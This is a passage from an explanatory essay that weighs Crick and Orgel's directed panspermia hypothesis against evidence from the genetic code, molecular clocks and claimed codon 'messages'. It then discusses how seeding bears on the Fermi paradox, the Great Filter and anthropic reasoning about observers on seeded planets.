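Crick and Orgel's argument would be stronger without a molybdenum-rich star, since any planet with plenty of oxygen might have a molybdenum-rich ocean, as Earth does now. Microbes adapted to that ocean could have brought their molybdenum enzymes to an Earth where the metal was scarce. But if the metal is as useful as Kaçar thinks, microbes that began near vents on Earth would have evolved such enzymes too, so the enzymes barely change the odds that Earth was seeded.

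### Why is there one genetic code?

The genetic code is the table by which cells translate three-letter sequences of DNA or RNA, called codons, into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In the standard code, 61 of the 64 codons each stand for one of 20 amino acids, and the other three mark the end of a protein. In 1973 every organism that biologists had examined appeared to use the same table.

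Crick and Orgel found it "a little surprising that organisms with somewhat different codes do not coexist". Seeding would explain this if all life on Earth descended from a single microbe carried on the ship. Several genetic codes might have existed on the senders' planet, but only one would have reached Earth.

Crick had already published an explanation of the universal genetic code that did not involve deliberate seeding. *The Origin of the Genetic Code* (Crick, 1968) contrasted two extreme theories. The stereochemical theory holds that each amino acid physically fits its own codons, so life anywhere with the same ingredients would develop much the same code. The frozen accident theory holds that the assignments arose largely by chance, but that organisms could not change them once they had many complex proteins. A cell that gave a codon a new meaning would alter every protein whose gene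 contained it, and most such cells would die.

Crick thought a physical fit unlikely for most amino acids. In one experiment, researchers altered a transfer RNA, a molecule that brings an amino acid to the place where the cell assembles proteins. They changed the part that recognizes the codon, but the molecule still picked up the same amino acid, tyrosine. If that part selected the amino acid by its shape, the change should have affected the result.

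The freezing explains why the genetic code stays the same over time. To explain why all organisms share it, Crick added that they must descend from one organism or, more strictly, one closely interbreeding population. Either could have lived on Earth.

The genetic code probably developed gradually, which makes it more puzzling that no organisms with other codes survive. Jukes proposed that an earlier code had only ten amino acids and that arginine was a late "intruder" that replaced a similar molecule, ornithine. Arginine has six of the 61 codons for amino acids, so it should make up nearly 10% of the amino acids in proteins if codons occurred at random. In the proteins Jukes surveyed, it averaged about 4% in organisms with complex cells and 3% in bacteria.

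If earlier genetic codes existed, organisms that used them probably lost to competitors. Sharing a code is also an advantage, because a microbe can use a gene from another species only if both translate it the same way. A common code could therefore have spread through a population that began with several. A generous assumption for Crick and Orgel is that seeding guaranteed a single code, while life that started on Earth had only an even chance of ending up with one. Even then, finding a single code would only double the odds that Earth was seeded.

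### Variant and rebuilt codes

The genetic code is not quite universal. In 1979 biologists found that the codon UGA, usually a stop signal, codes for the amino acid tryptophan in human mitochondria, the compartments that supply cells with energy. They later found other variants in some bacteria, yeasts and single-celled organisms called ciliates. Mitochondria are a likely place for such changes because they make few proteins of their own (13 in humans), so a new meaning for a codon does less damage there.

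Contrary to what Crick and Orgel believed, organisms with somewhat different genetic codes do coexist. But these variants do not point to separate origins. They differ from the standard code in only a few places, and Makukov and Shcherbak, who favor the seeding hypothesis, treat them as changes that happened after the last universal common ancestor (*SETI in Vivo*, 2017). We would expect descent from one stock with occasional later changes whether that stock arose on Earth or came from elsewhere.

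Laboratory work has since shown that much of the obstacle to changing the genetic code is historical. In 2019 Jason Chin's group at the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, where Crick had worked, built a strain of the bacterium *E. coli* that uses 61 codons instead of 64. In 2025 the same laboratory reported a strain that uses only 57. To make it, the researchers replaced the unwanted codons with synonyms throughout the genome, which took more than 100,000 changes. The bacteria survived, though they grow more slowly.

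Removing synonymous codons from a genome frees them, and researchers can then assign them to other amino acids, as they have done in the 61-codon strain. Other genetic codes are evidently chemically possible. The number of coordinated changes required suggests why such codes so rarely evolve in organisms with large genomes, as the frozen accident theory predicts.

### A clone or a mixed cargo?

Crick and Orgel explained the universality of the genetic code by suggesting that all life on Earth is a clone descended from a single organism. This conflicts with their proposal that the ship carry several kinds of microbe, since more than one kind might have survived.

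One way to reconcile the two is to suppose that only one kind took hold. Another is to suppose that all the kinds used the same code because they were related on their home planet. But then the single code on that planet needs explaining, and the obvious explanation is common descent and a frozen accident. That explanation would work equally well on Earth, so the seeding would explain nothing about the code.

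Crick later argued that senders would almost certainly have included eukaryotes, organisms such as yeast whose cells have a nucleus, along with simpler microbes. The fossil record suggests that eukaryotes appeared on Earth much later than bacteria. If Earth was seeded, either the senders left eukaryotes out or the eukaryotes died soon after arrival. Crick considered their late appearance quite a good argument against the hypothesis, but it depends on guessing what the senders would have packed. They might have sent only bacteria to a planet without oxygen.

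If the ship carried several kinds of organism and at least two survived, one possible test is to date their last common ancestor. Their lineages could have separated on the senders' planet long before the launch, which would make that ancestor older than Earth. On Crick and Orgel's timetable, life on the home planet could have been up to 4 billion years old when the ship left, so the ancestor could have lived some 8 billion years ago.

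Biologists date such ancestors with molecular clocks. They count the differences that have accumulated between related genes and convert them into years, using fossils and events of known age to set the rate. In 2024 Edmund Moody and colleagues used genes that had duplicated before the last universal common ancestor, which let them date the same branchings twice. They estimated that the ancestor lived about 4.2 billion years ago, with a range of 4.09 to 4.33 billion.

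Moody and colleagues did not find an ancestor older than Earth, but their method could hardly have found one. They set the oldest plausible date at the giant impact that formed the Moon, about 4.5 billion years ago, reasoning that it would have sterilized the planet. That limit is reasonable if life began here, but using it to test whether life began here is circular.

The test would be hard even without the limit. The date would then depend on extrapolating from much younger fossils, and if genes changed faster early on, the ancestor would look older than it was. That uncertainty would hide a split that happened a few hundred million years before the launch, though a split several billion years before it might still be detectable. Time spent frozen on the ship would add little to the estimated age, because cells that do not reproduce accumulate few genetic changes. The test could not detect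 a clone at all, because its last common ancestor would have lived at or after the landing.

Moody and colleagues estimated that the common ancestor had genes for roughly 2,600 proteins, which makes it about as complex as many living bacteria. This finding fits seeding better than either of Crick and Orgel's clues. If the date is right, evolution had only about 300 million years after the Moon-forming impact to produce such a cell. Under their hypothesis, a ship would have delivered one ready-made. But the date and the gene count are both uncertain, and nobody knows how quickly early evolution could work.

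Research reported in August 2026 suggests that bacteria and archaea evolved independently from a nonliving ancestor, according to *A New Study Points to Two Origins of Life on Earth* (Callier, 2026). *Life on Earth may have emerged not once, but twice* (Pappas) describes the same possibility. If this is correct, no single cell founded all life on Earth, so Crick and Orgel's clone never existed. Directed panspermia would then be possible only if the two lineages became cells on another planet and the ship carried both.

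### Looking for a message

A deliberate message would be far better evidence than life's use of a rare metal. Senders who hoped that intelligent beings would evolve from their microbes might have wanted to tell those beings where they came from. A plaque on the ship would not last billions of years, but a message stored inside the microbes could be copied as they reproduced.

In 1979 Hiromitsu Yokoo and Tairo Oshima looked for a message in the DNA of φX174, a small virus that infects bacteria. Its genes partly overlap, which struck them as a possible sign of design. They arranged parts of the sequence in a grid to look for a picture, but found no convincing one. A virus was an unpromising place to look because it is not an ancestor of the organisms the senders would have wanted to reach.

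Makukov and Shcherbak explain why ordinary DNA is also a poor place for a message. Mutations would scramble any sequence that did nothing for the cell, and genome comparisons have found no functionless segment that most organisms share unchanged. The genes for translating DNA into protein are the most stable, but they have practically no room for extra text. They conclude that the best place is the genetic code itself. Chemistry does not fix which codons stand for which amino acids, and selection protects those assignments. The senders would have had to rewrite the microbes' genomes to fit a new code, a much larger job than building the 57-codon bacterium.

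In 2013 Shcherbak and Makukov announced that they had found such a message, and put the probability that chance and known evolutionary processes had produced it at less than one in 10 trillion. They counted the protons and neutrons in amino acids. Each amino acid has a standard part, which normally contains 74 of these particles, and a side chain that varies. Eight amino acids have a block of four codons in which the third letter makes no difference. The side chains of these eight add up to 333 and the standard parts to 592, both multiples of 37. Shcherbak and Makukov found many more such totals by grouping the amino acids in other ways.

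The sums are multiples of 37 only after an adjustment. In the amino acid proline, the side chain loops back and joins the standard part, which therefore has 73 particles instead of 74. Shcherbak and Makukov moved one particle, on paper, from the side chain to the standard part. Without that step, the totals are 334 and 591. They regarded the adjustment as a sign of intelligence, because no natural process would make it. A simpler explanation is that they made it because it gave the pattern they wanted.

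The stated odds have the same weakness. They measure how rarely a random code would show these particular patterns, but the researchers chose the patterns after studying the real code. They could have counted atoms or electrons, grouped the codons differently, or looked for multiples of another number. With enough choices, a determined search will find something striking in almost any table. To calculate fair odds, researchers would have to repeat the whole search on random codes, with the same freedom to adjust it, and see how often they found something equally striking.

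*SETI in Vivo* tries to answer this criticism by deriving the method from general principles, and reports that the known variant genetic codes lack the patterns. But the researchers had already found the patterns in the standard code by trial and error, so it is hard to know how much the patterns influenced the choice of principles. It is also unsurprising that patterns selected in the standard code are missing from codes that differ from it.

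Makukov and Shcherbak also describe a mark that nobody on Earth could recognize. Senders who wanted only to identify their own microbes later could have reassigned a few codons arbitrarily. Detecting the change would require a sample of the original cells from their planet.

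## Does seeding answer Fermi's question?

Crick and Orgel did not mention Fermi in their 1973 paper. Fermi had asked his question over lunch in 1950, but the argument that made it famous came in 1975, when the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued that any civilization able to cross interstellar space should have reached Earth long ago, so the absence of visitors suggests that no such civilizations exist. Crick connected seeding to Fermi's question in 1981, opening *Life Itself* with the question and the physicist Leo Szilard's reply that the aliens are already among us but call themselves Hungarians. Other writers have since regularly included seeding in their lists of possible answers.

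### Seeding in the catalogues

Webb (2015), in *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens ... WHERE IS EVERYBODY?*, discusses 75 solutions to the paradox. Solution 6, "They Exist and They Are Us", is in the chapter *They Are (or Were) Here*, alongside flying saucers and the idea that the night sky is a simulation built to deceive us.

Webb takes seeding seriously because all species on Earth are related and because life appeared with "almost indecent haste" once the planet had formed. Webb finds Crick and Orgel's two clues less persuasive, since biochemists have more orthodox explanations for both. Webb also doubts that anyone could now tell whether the first cells arose on Earth, fell in a meteorite or came by spacecraft. A convincing theory of an origin on Earth, Webb adds, would make panspermia unnecessary. Webb concludes that the evidence for seeding is weak but that it remains a possible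 answer to Fermi's question.

Webb's first edition, from 2002, had 50 solutions to the Fermi paradox. In *Where is Everybody?*, a review of that edition, Williams writes that in eight of them aliens are here, and that Webb concludes we are alone in the galaxy. Williams calls panspermia the most feasible of the eight but says it fails, because anyone who seeded Earth presumably seeded every other suitable planet too. Webb's 2015 entry does not contain this objection, so it may be Williams's own.

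Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, sorts the solutions by the assumption each one rejects. Seeding falls among the "solipsist" solutions, which deny that aliens are absent and hold that our observations mislead us. Ćirković regards the class as a last resort but considers seeding one of its more viable members. Seeding would gain support, for example, if microbes from human spacecraft accidentally started evolving on another planet or moon. The "solipsist" label fits seeding poorly, though, because seeding requires only that we have mistaken the origin of bacteria, while most solipsist solutions require someone to be deceiving us.

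Seeding contrasts most clearly with the zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball published in the same issue of *Icarus* as Crick and Orgel's paper. Ball proposed that advanced civilizations have set Earth aside as a kind of wildlife reserve and hide from us. This requires every civilization within reach to follow the rule for as long as anyone is here to notice, whereas seeding requires only that one civilization acted once. Webb objects that a single rule-breaker would defeat the zoo hypothesis, and that it does not explain why nobody settled Earth when it had only single-celled life.

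Directed panspermia is compatible with the zoo hypothesis. Senders who seeded Earth as an experiment, one of the motives Webb suggests, would have had a reason to leave it alone afterwards. But the combination shares the zoo hypothesis's main weakness, because other civilizations would also have had to leave Earth alone for 4 billion years.

### Three puzzles in one question

"Where is everybody?" combines three puzzles: why there is no trace of aliens on Earth, why we see none elsewhere today, and why civilizations are few, if they are.

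Seeding would make life on Earth the missing trace of aliens, but it accounts for only one arrival, about 4 billion years ago. Hart's argument concerned the absence of aliens here now, and seeding does not explain why none have come since.

To explain why we see no other civilizations, directed panspermia needs one assumption about what became of the senders and another about everyone else. Ćirković, following a 1983 review by the astronomer David Brin, prefers solutions that rely on few independent causes. The death of one civilization cannot explain why we see none if there were thousands of others.

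Crick and Orgel's senders may have been right to think that they were alone. If so, life rarely begins, and few civilizations arose without seeding. But that rarity would explain the silence equally well if Earth's life had begun here. Seeding would add to the number of civilizations, since some of the seeded planets might produce their own.

### What became of the senders?

Crick and Orgel ended by asking whether the senders or their descendants were still alive. They wondered whether the senders' star had warmed up and "frizzled them", or whether they had moved to another system in a short-range ship. They also asked whether the senders had destroyed themselves, "either by too much aggression or too little".

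The senders probably could not have stayed on their home planet. That planet would now be at least 8 billion years old on Crick and Orgel's timetable. A star like the Sun makes a planet like Earth too hot for life after 5 or 6 billion years. Unless the senders' star was smaller and longer-lived, their planet became uninhabitable at least 2 billion years ago.

The senders, however, would have had a billion years or more of warning, and a society that could send microbes to other stars might have learned to travel there too. After moving once, it could move again. So the senders probably either died out fairly early or kept spreading, in which case Hart would expect us to have noticed them.

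Crick and Orgel also thought we were unlikely to be the senders' only descendants. Seeding a planet is so difficult that the senders would presumably have tried many times. If their rockets had a short range, we might have "cousins" on nearby planets, and the galaxy might be lifeless except for "a local village" that includes us.

If other planets near Earth were seeded too, they would no longer be close to us. The Sun orbits the center of the galaxy about once every 230 million years, so it has gone around about 17 times in 4 billion years, and the stars that were once its neighbors have drifted far apart. Life related to ours could now be almost anywhere along the Sun's path around the galaxy, or well to either side of it.

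Makukov and Shcherbak suggest a more specific place to look. In their version, the senders aimed at a cloud of gas that was about to collapse into a cluster of hundreds or thousands of stars, including the Sun. Planets around the other stars from that cluster might have life related to ours, even if only microbes. Such clusters usually break up within a few million years, but astronomers are trying to identify the Sun's former neighbors using precise measurements from the Gaia spacecraft.

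If astronomers could detect life on many planets, the locations of those planets might show whether it had spread between them. *Statistical Signatures of Panspermia in Exoplanet Surveys* (2015) models panspermia as an epidemic in which each inhabited system can infect others, so inhabited systems cluster instead of being scattered at random. Clustering alone could not show whether life had travelled by spacecraft or on rocks, and after 4 billion years of mixing, a single ancient seeding campaign might leave no pattern.

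### Does seeding make the silence stranger?

If Earth was seeded, the silence can't be explained by saying that nobody has ever managed to cross interstellar space, because the senders' ship did. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), a civilization could send probes throughout the galaxy in 650,000 years at a tenth of light speed. Hart allowed up to 2 million years, including a pause at each new star. At that pace, the senders could have done this 2,000 times in 4 billion years. Ćirković gives a range of 1 million to 100 million years for colonizing the galaxy, and even at the slowest pace the senders could have done it 40 times.

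Ćirković uses this timescale against seeding. If the senders survived, they should be immensely old and powerful, yet we see no sign of them. If they died out, life on some of the other planets they seeded should have evolved faster than life on Earth, and we see no sign of that life either.

One reply is that sending microbes is much easier than settling. A colony must keep its settlers alive, and a self-replicating probe of the kind the physicist Frank Tipler proposed in 1980 must mine raw materials and build copies of itself. A civilization might therefore have been able to seed planets long before it could settle them. But unless it died out, it would have had to remain at that stage for 4 billion years, which is hard to believe.

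A better reply is that a doomed civilization has an unusually strong reason to seed other planets. Webb suggests that the senders may have faced a global catastrophe and wanted their genetic material to survive. This motive is speculative, but the same catastrophe would explain both why they sent the ship and why they have been silent since.

The absence of other relics in the Solar System is weaker evidence. Erosion and plate tectonics have destroyed nearly all of the surface Earth had 4 billion years ago. Ćirković concedes that it is still "an act of faith" to say that the rest of the Solar System holds no alien artifacts, because there is so much space to search.

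These replies help explain why we see no sign of the civilization that seeded Earth, but not why we see no civilizations from other planets it seeded. *Statistical Signatures of Panspermia* offers a partial answer. If life spreads between stars like an epidemic, it starts in most systems at nearly the same time, so no planet has a head start of billions of years, and the Fermi paradox may be somewhat less severe. But small differences in the pace of evolution would restore it. If life on one seeded planet evolved 1 percent faster than on Earth, its civilization would be 40 million years ahead of ours, which is 20 times Hart's upper limit on the time needed to cross the galaxy.

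Ours might be the first civilization to arise on a seeded planet. If the senders' planets were going to produce ten civilizations in all, and nothing set Earth apart, the chance that ours came first would be one in ten, and if they were going to produce a thousand, it would be one in a thousand. Another possibility is that microbes almost never evolve into technological species, so the senders could have filled the galaxy with bacteria and left it silent. This is a reasonable guess, because Earth had only single-celled life for most of its history. But in that case the rarity of intelligence, rather than seeding, would explain the silence.

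### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever prevents dead matter from becoming a civilization that spreads visibly through space. The filter might lie in our past, for instance if life hardly ever begins, or in our future, if civilizations at our level almost always fail.

If someone seeded Earth, the difficulty of abiogenesis could still explain why so few civilizations arose independently. But the senders would have got past abiogenesis and every later step up to interstellar flight, which humans have not yet mastered, and then apparently failed to spread. The obstacle for the only other civilization we knew of would therefore have come after the stage humans have reached.

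A simple calculation shows roughly how bad this news would be. If we start with no idea what share of civilizations at our level go on to spread, and treat every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, our chance of spreading is one-half. One known failure lowers it to one-third, and ten would lower it to one-twelfth. These figures probably exaggerate the danger, because if the senders had spread everywhere, they might well have settled Earth, and nobody would have evolved here to notice. Observers descended from deliberately sent microbes would therefore tend to find that their senders had failed, even if most senders succeed.

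Turchin (2020), in *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia*, reaches a gloomier conclusion about panspermia between stars in general. If life needs to begin only once to reach the galaxy's roughly 10 billion habitable planets, the difficulty of abiogenesis cannot explain why the galaxy is silent. Turchin sees three main possibilities: civilizations destroy themselves, they hide, or colonizers have already set out and will arrive soon. But Turchin also allows for an obstacle in our past, such as the evolution of multicellular life. Seeding skips only the origin of life, so the obstacle could be any later step that Earth has already passed.

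### Life's early start

Life appeared early in Earth's history, which would be surprising if abiogenesis usually took many billions of years. Many astrobiologists therefore infer that abiogenesis is easy. Ćirković counts this evidence among the developments that have made the Fermi paradox more serious, since easy abiogenesis implies that many planets are inhabited.

If a ship brought the first cells, life's early appearance on Earth would reflect when the ship arrived and would not be evidence that life begins easily. That would remove one reason to expect a crowded galaxy.

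Even if life began on Earth, its early start is weak evidence that abiogenesis is easy. Turchin expects the brightening Sun to evaporate the oceans in 100 million to 1 billion years. If life had started more than a billion years later and evolved at the same pace, the oceans would have evaporated before observers evolved. Observers on a planet like ours will therefore tend to find that life started early, whether abiogenesis is easy or hard.

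Makukov and Shcherbak use life's early start on Earth as evidence for seeding. If the senders seeded the cloud from which the Sun formed, dormant microbes were already present while the planets formed, and an early start is "expected rather than surprising". But the microbes would have had to survive that process. Any on Earth would probably have died in the impact that formed the Moon, so the ones that started life here would have had to arrive later from comets or asteroids.

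Crick and Orgel's version does not predict that life on Earth began early. A ship could have arrived at any time while Earth was lifeless, and nothing in their argument favors the first few hundred million years. Observers need time to evolve, but that favors an early arrival and an early origin on Earth equally.

### Are observers more likely to live on seeded planets?

Makukov and Shcherbak also offer a statistical argument, based on the fact that seeded planets can outnumber those where life began unaided. Even if life began only once, many civilizations could eventually exist, and all but one would live on seeded planets. They had already suggested in *Space ethics to test directed panspermia* (2014) that an intelligent being in today's galaxy may be more likely to live on a seeded planet than on one where life began.

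They add that seeding requires only that life began once, which we know happened, whereas the usual search for aliens assumes that it began at least twice. This is a fair point against people who find seeding too speculative but expect to pick up radio signals from unrelated aliens. It does not count against the view that life began once, on Earth, and that there are no aliens.

A simple example shows how much the statistical argument depends on its assumptions. In it, one civilization arises unaided and has a 1 percent chance of seeding 1,000 planets, 10 of which would produce observers. For simplicity, every civilization has the same number of observers.

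There are two possible histories. In one, which has a probability of 99 percent, the original civilization is the only one. In the other, which has a probability of 1 percent, there are 11 civilizations, 10 of them on seeded planets. Suppose first that we are equally likely to be any of the observers in whichever history is real. The chance that we are on a seeded planet is then 1 percent times 10/11, or about 0.9 percent.

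Some philosophers would also give more weight to histories with more observers, reasoning that our own existence is more likely if many observers exist. Under this rule, called the self-indication assumption, the history without seeding gets a weight of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the history with seeding gets 0.01 × 11 = 0.11. Seeded civilizations account for 0.10 of that 0.11, so the chance that we are one of them is 0.10 divided by the total weight of 1.10, or about 9 percent.

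| Chance that the original civilization seeds | Seeded planets that produce observers | Chance that we are seeded, without weighting histories | Chance that we are seeded, with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 50% | 10 | 45% | 83% |

Without the weighting, the chance that we are seeded can never exceed the chance that seeding happened at all, but with it, enough seeded civilizations can overcome almost any initial doubt. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the problem with a "presumptuous philosopher", who tells physicists they need not test two theories because the one with a trillion times as many observers must be about a trillion times as likely. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković examines several arguments for the self-indication assumption and finds them flawed or inconclusive.

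Turchin argues that the dispute matters less if the universe is very large. Suppose 10,000 civilizations arise unaided in different places, and about 100 of them seed planets that produce 1,000 more. All 11,000 exist, so a randomly chosen one has a 9 percent chance of being on a seeded planet, with no need to weight possible histories. But this works only if the 1 percent is the share of civilizations that seed. If it is our estimate of the chance that microbes can survive the journey at all, then seeding works either everywhere or nowhere, and the disagreement between 0.9 and 9 percent returns.

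None of these figures accounts for the silence. If more civilizations were seeded, we are more likely to be one of them, but we would also be more likely to have noticed a relative. In the toy case, we would have ten relatives, the senders and the nine other civilizations they seeded. If one civilization in ten spreads through the galaxy early enough for us to see it, the chance that none of the ten became visible is about 35 percent. Allowing for this lowers the 9 percent figure to about 3 percent.

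With 1,000 relatives, the chance of silence is less than one in 10⁴⁵, and the 91 percent figure falls to almost zero. The argument keeps most of its strength only if each relative had at most about a one in a thousand chance of becoming visible. If the chance was that low because relatives reached our level and then failed, humans would have similarly poor prospects of spreading through the galaxy.
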